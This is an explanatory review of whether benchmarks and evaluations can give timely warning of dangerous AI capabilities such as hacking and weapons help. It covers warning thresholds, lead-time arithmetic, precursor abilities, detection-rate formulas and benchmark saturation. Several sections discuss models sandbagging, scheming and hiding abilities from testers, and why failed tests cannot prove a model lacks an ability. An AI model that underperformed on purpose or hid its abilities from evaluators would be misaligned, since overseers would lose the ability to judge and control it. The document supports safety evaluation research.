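# Are benchmarks enough to give early warning of dangerous AI capabilities?

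## What an early warning of a dangerous AI capability is

An early warning of a dangerous AI capability is a sign, arriving while there is still time to prepare, that an AI model will soon be able to do severe harm or help a person do it. The concern is mostly with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. These models acquire their abilities by training on very large amounts of text and practicing tasks, rather than by having each ability programmed in, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it afterwards. Most of these abilities are useful, but a few, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at guiding someone through making a biological weapon, could be used to kill many people or cause large financial losses. Companies and governments want to know about those abilities before a model has them, and their most plentiful evidence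 is the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. An example is a list of chemistry questions with an answer key. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, similarly defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. "Evaluation" is a broader term that also covers tests that aren't benchmarks, such as a week in which security specialists probe a model in whatever way seems promising.

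A dangerous capability is one that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Capabilities come in degrees, so companies set a danger threshold, the level at which they think stronger safeguards are necessary. The warning level is far enough below that threshold to leave time to prepare. Lead time is the time between a warning and when the dangerous capability becomes available for use.

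Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's published rules for handling such capabilities, has the same parts under other names. Google calls the danger thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and the warning levels "alert thresholds". An alert threshold is designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The margin between the two is a "safety buffer", and Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

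The faster AI progresses, the further below the danger threshold the warning level has to be. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs four months to build new safeguards. Its newest model could pass the warning level the day after a test, and the company would find out three months later. The warning level therefore has to be at least seven months of progress below the danger threshold. If progress then doubles in speed, models improve twice as much in seven months, and the old warning level no longer gives the company enough time.

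Hacking provides a recent example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower of two danger thresholds, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model at the upper one, Critical, also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, describes two ways for a model to reach Critical in hacking. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was already at that level. It had rated earlier models at High. The public still had some lead time because it could not yet use Astra, but OpenAI had little or none. If Astra had the ability, a Critical model was already running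 on the company's own computers. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

An example from biology comes closer to an early warning. OpenAI recalled in the same post that in June 2025, as its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it set out the safeguards, further testing and outside expertise it was preparing. In Google's wording, a model crosses such a threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. By that standard, an alarming fact in a chatbot's answer counts for little if anyone can look it up in a library.

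Warnings can fail in two ways. In a missed alarm, a dangerous capability arrives without a timely warning. For example, a company might release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, after it seemed unable to do so in tests. In a false alarm, a warning comes but the capability does not. For example, a company might spend months restricting biologists' use of a model that would have given a novice no real help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls policymakers' position between these errors an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It is often hard to tell afterwards which error, if either, a company made. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help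 to novices in developing biological weapons. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether those were false alarms, since that depends on whether the models could in fact have given such help.

### Present ability, future ability and harm

A test score is evidence about what a model can do now. In December 2026, for example, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the most difficult cyber range yet from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete, multi-step attack. Passing such a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states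 that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

A score for today's model is only one input to a forecast of what the next model will be able to do. It is easier to predict how soon an existing ability will spread than when a new one will first appear. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, anyone with enough computing power will have access to a new hacking ability a few months after it first appears in a closed model. Defenders can use that estimate to plan.

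Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends on who can get access to the model, whether any of them wants to do damage, how good the safeguards are, and how fast defenders can fix weaknesses. It also depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with an ability when nobody has asked for harm, which is why the Singapore document treats propensity as something to assess separately from capability. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, can help an attacker exploit them or an engineer fix them first. A warning that a model has passed a danger threshold may therefore be right even if no disaster follows, because the warning was about the capability.

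### Where the idea came from

Researchers were looking for early signs of AI progress before the current generation of models. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) takes its name from the canaries that coal miners took underground to detect bad air. In its method, experts meet to draw causal graphs, which are diagrams of which advances lead to which others, and use them to identify milestones that would signal larger changes. One of its two examples concerns harmful effects of language models.

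Whittlestone also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which tied early warning to the testing of individual models. Its contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper defines "extreme" as damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of social and political order. It proposes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability of a model to copy itself and spread. Its cautious rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities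 would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong.

The paper is most specific about when to test. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models, including earlier models and small experimental ones, and tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. During the run, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it can delay or pause the run, study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before release, outside researchers and auditors also test the model, and the results help the developer decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. The developer then releases the model in stages and monitors it, because users find applications that no tester thought of. The test results also guide how tightly the developer guards the model against theft and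 what it reports to regulators and competitors.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted the tasks to range widely in difficulty, so that researchers could track a model's progress toward a danger threshold, ideally with a numerical score. This requirement matters particularly for lead time, because easier tasks give warning as a model approaches the threshold, whereas a test so hard that only a dangerous model passes it detects the danger only once it exists.

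The phrase "early warning system" comes from *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a plain-language summary of a paper, written for DeepMind's website. The phrase suggests somewhat more than the paper claimed. The paper called model evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*", and the summary acknowledged that evaluation would miss some risks because they depend on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

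### What a warning system contains

People who work on floods, storms and earthquakes use "early warning" to mean a whole system, of which the measuring instrument is only one part. *Early warning system*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard and its possible consequences, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. It adds that the whole system can fail if one element fails or if the elements are poorly coordinated.

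For AI, knowledge of the risk means knowing which abilities would let which people do what damage, and how much of that damage they could already do. This work comes before any benchmark because it determines which tasks to include. It is easy to neglect even for familiar hazards. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025), fewer than a third of countries report having capabilities for risk knowledge, and it remains the least developed of the four elements of early warning worldwide.

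A benchmark covers only part of the second element. It works like a river gauge, which measures the water level at one place and time. Someone still has to forecast when the river will flood and whose houses the water will reach. For a model, that means estimating when a later version will cross the danger threshold and what people could then do with it. A benchmark also does not measure dangers that nobody thought to include in it.

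People and institutions are responsible for communicating a warning and responding to it. A company usually sees its own test results first, and outsiders depend on its willingness to publish them. In the Astra case, OpenAI published its conclusion within about a day of reaching it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a second OpenAI post eleven days later, described the response. The company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It had also extended its monitoring of models at work, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity itself. Besides the test results, OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down, a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models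 and datasets.

A complete warning system can greatly reduce deaths. The WMO reported that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems for natural hazards than in countries with limited ones. That comparison likely overstates the effect of warnings alone, because richer countries probably also have sturdier buildings and better hospitals.

### The case for benchmarks

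A benchmark may be only a gauge, but it is easy to reuse. Most of the work is in writing the tasks and checking the answers, which is done once. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) argues that the test then stays fixed and only the AI system changes, so an organisation can rerun it for every new model and after every change to an old one. Tests that need panels of experts or months of laboratory work are much harder to repeat.

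Inexpensive tests can be run more often, which gives earlier warning. By the arithmetic above, a company that tested monthly instead of quarterly would gain two months in the worst case. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up. The company kept slower examinations by experts to check that the automated ones measure the right things.

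Fixed tasks also make it possible to compare models across companies and years. A single benchmark allows this only for a while, since most reach saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this problem by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one common scale. The method links models through shared tests. If one model took an old test and a middle one, and another took the middle test and a new one, the middle test links the two models. With enough such links, the method can place models from different years in one series, and Ho and colleagues found that they could use it to detect rapid accelerations in progress. Evidence of an acceleration is among the most useful information for anyone relying on a safety buffer.

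Google uses scores on general benchmarks, along with facts such as a model's size and origin, to help decide whether a new version differs enough from the last to need a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. It may also run light versions of its early warning tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that a model remains below a threshold. Because these lighter checks help determine when Google runs the full assessment, a dangerous model that scores low on them may never receive one.

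### How to judge a warning

Weather services have long experience of grading their own alarms. The US National Weather Service counts about 1,400 tornadoes in an average year and reports three measures of its warnings, which Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) examined in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general:

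- Probability of detection is the share of a tornado's track, minute by minute, that lay inside a warning area while the warning was in force, averaged over the year's tornadoes. The goal is at least 72%.
- Lead time is the average interval between the warning and the tornado, with zero for every minute of track that had no warning. The goal is at least 13 minutes.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The goal is at most 71%.

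The service met its false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years and consistently missed its other two goals. Bewley and colleagues also found that its parent agency did not assess how the way it communicated warnings affected what the public did.

A goal that tolerates seven false alarms in ten is reasonable for tornadoes, because an hour in the cellar does little harm compared with a tornado that arrives without warning. A false alarm about an AI model can be far more disruptive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, and a developer that had gone through this several times for nothing would be slow to do it again. There also aren't 1,400 events a year from which to calculate a detection rate. Models rarely cross danger thresholds, each crossing is different, and it may remain unclear whether one happened at all. Much of the evidence on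 AI warnings therefore has to come from single cases and experiments, which can't yet give percentages as firm as the weather service's. A benchmark score, or any other sign of danger, can still be judged by the same standard, which is whether it arrives early enough, is right often enough, and leads anyone to act.

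## What theory says tests can and cannot show

Some limits on early warning follow from logic and apply to any test of what a model does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known pessimistic case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They examined safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. These arguments often assume that if a model does not show a dangerous ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to do harm, and that testers will see easier abilities, called precursors, before dangerous ones develop. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that neither assumption has much support and that more thorough testing cannot solve the problem.

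### What a pass and a failure prove

Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model finds and exploits a certain kind of software flaw, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart accept such results as conclusive, but only for tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard hacking test will probably answer about 60% of similar questions. Real attacks differ from test questions, and the model may do much better when it has more freedom. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the test showed, and nobody can tell from the score how much more.

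To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a failed test would have to put an upper bound on what the model can do. This is much harder than showing that a model has an ability, because a model can have an ability and still fail the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A model may fail because its instructions were poor or it lacked the right tools. Google's Project Naptime greatly raised a model's hacking score by giving it better tools, without changing the model itself. A model may also pick up a missing skill from examples in its instructions, so narrowly failing every part of a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model is safe.

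A model might also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved that this possibility makes a failure weaker evidence than a pass. The proof concerns which differences a model and its tester can perceive, but a language exam illustrates the idea. A fluent French speaker can imitate a beginner, but not vice versa. If the imitation is perfect, no examiner can detect it from the answers alone, however good the examiner's French is. Mahran concluded that testers who rely on behaviour alone cannot show that a model lacks an ability unless they assume that it is cooperating. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but a real model might be unable to find it, because it would need to know how a weaker model behaves, including which mistakes it makes.

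Even without deception, testers can miss a behaviour because it is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studied harmful behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. If each test input triggers the behaviour with probability ε, then m independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. If one input in 1,000 triggers it, a tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. A benchmark of 300 questions would miss it roughly three times in four. Users may encounter the same behaviour far more often than testers do. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow but a customer drives daily in a snowy region.

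Testers can partly make up for small samples by extrapolating. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a modest test is to produce a bad response, then projects the risk to the much larger number of queries a released model receives. This could substitute for tests with billions of queries, which nobody can run. It works only if future queries resemble the tested ones, and attackers have strong reason to send unusual queries.

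### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

Companies still have to decide whether a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs simpler stand-ins, called proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real attack. The model must fail these tasks even after developers train it to pass them. The argument also requires that such training reliably brings out hidden ability and that the model does not become more capable while in use. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are.

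Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, concluding that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to Google DeepMind, a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and tests indicated that this one fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, who worked on the argument one day a week for three months, found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

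The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone trying to hide anything. If an AI model could cause similar damage through one bad change to an important system, a test showing that it is bad at stealth would not be very reassuring.

The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a decision to deploy the model, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision. Their grades suggest that a model's failure on well-designed tests is some evidence, but not proof, that it lacks an ability, and that this evidence weakens as the claim extends to tasks less like those tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. A company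 that takes a model's failure on a test to mean the model is safe is therefore more likely to be too confident than too cautious.

### Warning from precursor abilities

Early warning does not require an upper bound on a model's abilities if an easier ability reliably appears before the dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursors as smaller components that a model must have before it can gain a more advanced capability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, took the idea from event trees, branching diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how one event could lead to another. On this view, danger increases gradually as a model acquires more of the components.

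A company using this approach picks a dangerous ability, works out what should come before it, tests for that, and stops development or release if the precursor appears before safeguards are ready. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a companion to their main paper, list the assumptions behind such a plan. Besides thinking of every relevant threat, testers have to assume that:

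- The precursor is necessary. If a model can reach the dangerous ability by another route, it may never show the expected signs.
- The tests measure the precursor properly, and testers get the model to show it.
- The gap between the precursor and the danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- Testers know about everything that is making models better, including data and training methods as well as computing power, and can predict the effect on later models.

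Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming such an order in general. The assumption is safest when the earlier ability is part of the dangerous task itself, since a model that can carry out a long attack on a network must be able to carry out the individual steps. However, this kind of precursor may leave little time, because a model that can already do every step may not need much more progress to put them together.

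The plan can fail if tests are too far apart, because models can go from the precursor to the dangerous ability before the next scheduled test. A company can reduce this risk by testing more often or by choosing an easier precursor.

More frequent testing does not help if there is no usable precursor. The dangerous ability may arrive without the expected signs, or at the same time as them because one improvement produced both. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better elicitation could make both appear at once. Someone could find new tools or instructions that raise an existing model's scores on the easy and the dangerous tasks together, without any new training run for a company to monitor.

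Researchers can sometimes find a precursor where ordinary tests show none. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks on which small language models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. The researchers gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training and fitting a curve to the results, they estimated when the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases they accurately predicted whether it would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

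This is encouraging, but Snell and colleagues used four benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded, so they knew which abilities to look for. Testers looking for a new dangerous ability would have to think of it first and then find suitable training examples.

### Whether testers can overcome the limits

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for the misuse of models that already exist. Testers only have to find what an attacker could get such a model to do, not everything it can do, so it is enough to be better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. Companies can help by giving testers a version of the model without safety training, and by letting them train it further for dangerous tasks.

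That advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if someone steals them. It is also smaller against government hackers than against amateurs, and outsiders do not know how good the government hackers are. Barnett and Thiergart think present testing falls well short of the standard. Still, the obstacles they describe are mostly matters of effort, skill and security, which companies can improve.

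They are more pessimistic about a model that acts harmfully on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no person knows how to draw out, or it might sandbag. Further training can counter sandbagging on known tasks, but testers have no examples for training a model to reveal a kind of attack that no human has discovered. A company worried about misuse can still decide not to release a model after discovering a sudden new ability, but a model that acts harmfully on its own may already be dangerous while the company is training it and using it internally.

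Barnett and Thiergart write in their abstract that these limitations "cannot be overcome within the current paradigm", meaning the practice of judging ability from observed behaviour. They are right that tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability. However many times a model fails, some untried prompt, tool or training method might have worked, and by Mahran's theorem the model could also be hiding its ability. But their argument does not show that tests cannot give useful warnings. It rests partly on the fact that in 2024 nobody had a method for predicting the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities, or a track record of accurate forecasts. Researchers may yet develop both, and they themselves say that a good record would give forecasters some confidence. Sandbagging defeats a test only if models do it well, which researchers can investigate.

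Testers can also raise an alarm with only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, such as the model completing a task at the warning level, whereas they need an upper bound to declare it safe. A benchmark can therefore be a good alarm even though the absence of an alarm is little evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart take a similar view, writing that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken".

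Testers can also look inside the model instead of observing its behaviour. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers could in theory use an understanding of how a system works to argue that it lacks an ability. A tester with a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, does not have to wait for a rare harmful output to appear. Srivastava calculated that the number of samples needed then depends on the quality of the probe, and that a probe half as good needs four times as many. Mahran found that the asymmetry between passes and failures can also apply to probes, because a probe's failure to distinguish two internal states does not show that the model treats them alike.

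Barnett and Thiergart say they have no adequate replacement for evaluations. They recommend outside auditors with the same access as the developer, much stronger security, and limits set far lower than they would need to be if tests were reliable.

### Calculating the chance of detection

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculated how likely a set of tests is to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. They put all dangers on a single scale. An AI model's true level at time t is y_t, which nobody can observe directly. Testers have tests for many levels of danger, and their estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above y_t never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

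The quality of the tests at level u is their sensitivity, r(u). In a thin slice of the scale with width du, the tests have a chance of about r(u) × du of detecting the model's ability. The estimate ends up no higher than some level y only if the tests miss in every slice between y and y_t. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the probability F(y) that the estimate is no higher than y:

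F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from y to y_t.

The chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 minus F at that threshold. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the integral is just the sensitivity multiplied by the distance between the threshold and the true level. Suppose the threshold is 8 and the true level is 10. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the integral is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the integral is 0.2 and the chance is about 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, as are the others in this table:

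| True level (threshold is 8) | Chance of detection, sensitivity 0.5 | Chance of detection, sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 39% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 18% |
| 12 | 86% | 33% |

The chance that tests detect a model crossing a threshold is zero when it crosses and rises only as the model goes further past it. To give early warning, tests must therefore detect that the model has passed a lower warning level before it reaches the danger threshold. If the warning level is 5 and the danger threshold is 8, tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 78% chance of giving the warning by the time the model becomes dangerous. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the chance is 26%.

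Bova and colleagues used similar examples to show what happens when testers neglect harder tests. Their scale ran from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5, and they compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When each set covered the whole scale evenly, even the weaker one had less than a 10% chance of missing the threshold crossing altogether. They then cut sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had lacked the resources to write harder tests. The weaker set then had a 40% chance of missing the crossing. When they also moved the threshold above level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

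The formula puts dangers on one scale, but a model may be better at biology than at hacking, or become dangerous through a combination of moderate skills. The formula also leaves out false positives, so it cannot help a company weigh missed alarms against false ones. It does not represent models that resist testing either, although Bova and colleagues discuss this as a reason sensitivity might fall at higher levels. They looked at evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and found that sensitivity would be hard to infer from either organisation's evaluations.

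The formula also assumes that misses at different levels are independent. In practice, a single mistake, such as giving the model poor tools, can spoil every test. If there is a one-in-three chance of such a mistake, the chance of detection cannot exceed two in three, even with thousands of tests. Real detection rates could therefore be well below those the formula gives.

Bova and colleagues' advice on spending a limited testing budget depends less on exact numbers. They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of models' ability and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who spend everything near the current estimate tend to fall behind, because an estimate that is too low leads them to aim the next tests too low. Testers who spend everything on a distant threshold do not see models approaching it, and may take the lack of results as a sign that the danger is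 far off and cut the budget further. With a mixture, testers can track progress and limit the delay in noticing that models have crossed a threshold, which supports Shevlane and colleagues' request for tasks that range widely in difficulty. Bova and colleagues also warn that testers who start late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

### How much time a warning leaves

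Even a warning that comes the moment a model reaches the warning level may leave too little lead time. Suppose testers measure ability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every d months and the danger threshold is B times the warning level, the time horizon has to double log2(B) times to get from one to the other, which takes d × log2(B) months.

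For example, a company might set the warning level at tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours and the danger threshold at tasks that take 40 hours. B is then 4, which is two doublings. Suppose the company needs nine months to respond, which is the seven months for quarterly tests and new safeguards in the earlier example, plus two months to check the result and decide what to do.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. For hacking tasks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), gives AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months and its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. For a broader set of mostly software tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of about 3.6 months.

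| Doubling time | Time from 10-hour to 40-hour tasks | Compared with the nine months needed | Warning level that would leave nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 7 months to spare | 18-hour tasks |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | less than 2 weeks to spare | 11-hour tasks |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | almost 2 months short | 7-hour tasks |

A warning level that leaves plenty of time at the slowest rate therefore comes too late at the fastest. The company can lower the level, but each halving adds only one doubling time of warning, or 3.6 months at the fastest rate. A lower level also means asking people to make costly preparations for a more distant and less certain danger. Responding faster may be just as valuable. With monthly tests, the company would need only seven months, and the original warning level would be just early enough.

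Barnett and Thiergart's two failures correspond to small values of B. If B is 1.5, meaning the danger threshold is one and a half times the warning level, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months goes from one to the other in about two months, so a model could pass both between quarterly tests. If the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, B is 1 and there is no time between them.

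Poor elicitation also shortens the warning time. Suppose testers get a model to complete 10-hour tasks, but an attacker with better tools could get it to complete 20-hour tasks. If the danger threshold is 40 hours, the model is one doubling away instead of two, which leaves 3.6 months at the fastest rate. In general, if testers underestimate ability by a factor of E, they lose d × log2(E) months of warning, where d is the doubling time in months.

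The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but AISI reports that two models released after its February estimate substantially exceeded both of its trends. It also assumes that the company knows where on the scale the danger begins. AISI cautions that its measurements do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how well the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. A company can measure the doubling time at least roughly, but for now its value for B is largely a guess.

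## What benchmark scores cover, and how soon they stop being informative

A warning level is useful only if some test measures the dangerous ability and the test's scores still change as models improve. Researchers have found that many of the best-known benchmarks mostly measure other things, and that nearly half of the benchmarks in one large sample no longer distinguish between the leading models.

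### What the standard benchmarks cover

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. An accompanying code of practice lists thirteen capabilities, such as hacking and evading human oversight, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias, that developers of these models should assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this list ordinary benchmarks cover.

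They started with 23 benchmarks that appear in the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They kept five whose questions might relate to the EU's list, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total. The largest was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

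Specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then had three AI models label the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the specialists, so the researchers used it to label the whole collection. Its agreement with them on capabilities was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

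| Capability in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
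| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

Three capabilities had no questions, and seven had between 5 and 277, which Prandi and colleagues regard as token coverage. Even the largest count for any capability, 9,502, is misleading, because most of those questions only describe a picture or diagram in words. By contrast, Gemini labelled more than 100,000 questions as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Most of these were ordinary exam questions, on which any wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

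On the sample, Gemini found only about three quarters of the capability labels the specialists assigned. But even if the true number of weapons questions were several times 17, it would still be tiny for a collection of this size.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. A biology test from SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used, was among the original 23 but not the final six. The study also left out specialised and often confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but say such tests are not part of any standard public accounting. Their results therefore show that a high score on a general benchmark is almost no direct evidence about a model's weapons-related abilities or its ability to escape oversight, but not that companies fail to test for these abilities.

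Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes 206 tasks that the researchers made with 14 specialist data companies. The tasks cover eleven fields, including hacking, biology and AI systems that improve AI. But that averages fewer than 20 tasks per field, and the researchers chose the fields for their economic value. A model could do well at the biology that drug companies pay for and still be little help with a weapon, or the reverse.

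No list of capabilities can be complete. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmarks miss risks that arise when people use models in new fields or for new kinds of task. As a modest remedy, the checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers state which risks their benchmark excludes.

### When scores stop moving

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Most came from 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers released between 2022 and 2025, and others were widely cited in research. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark that might affect how long it stays useful, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

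Their measure of saturation compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. For a benchmark of n questions, they estimate how much the gap between the two could vary by chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Dividing the actual gap by this amount gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that the gap is small enough to be noise. If a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.93. If the two scores were 60% and 40%, it would be 0.19.

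Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they class as high. Fourteen of those had an index of 0.9 or above.

The figure of nearly half depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Using n itself, as in the usual formula for sampling error, lowers the index in the first example from 0.93 to 0.24. When they made this change for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same band, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of nearly half.

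Age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The age trend was modest: 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Switching from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers did not help either, and the two groups of benchmarks in that comparison were similar in size and age.

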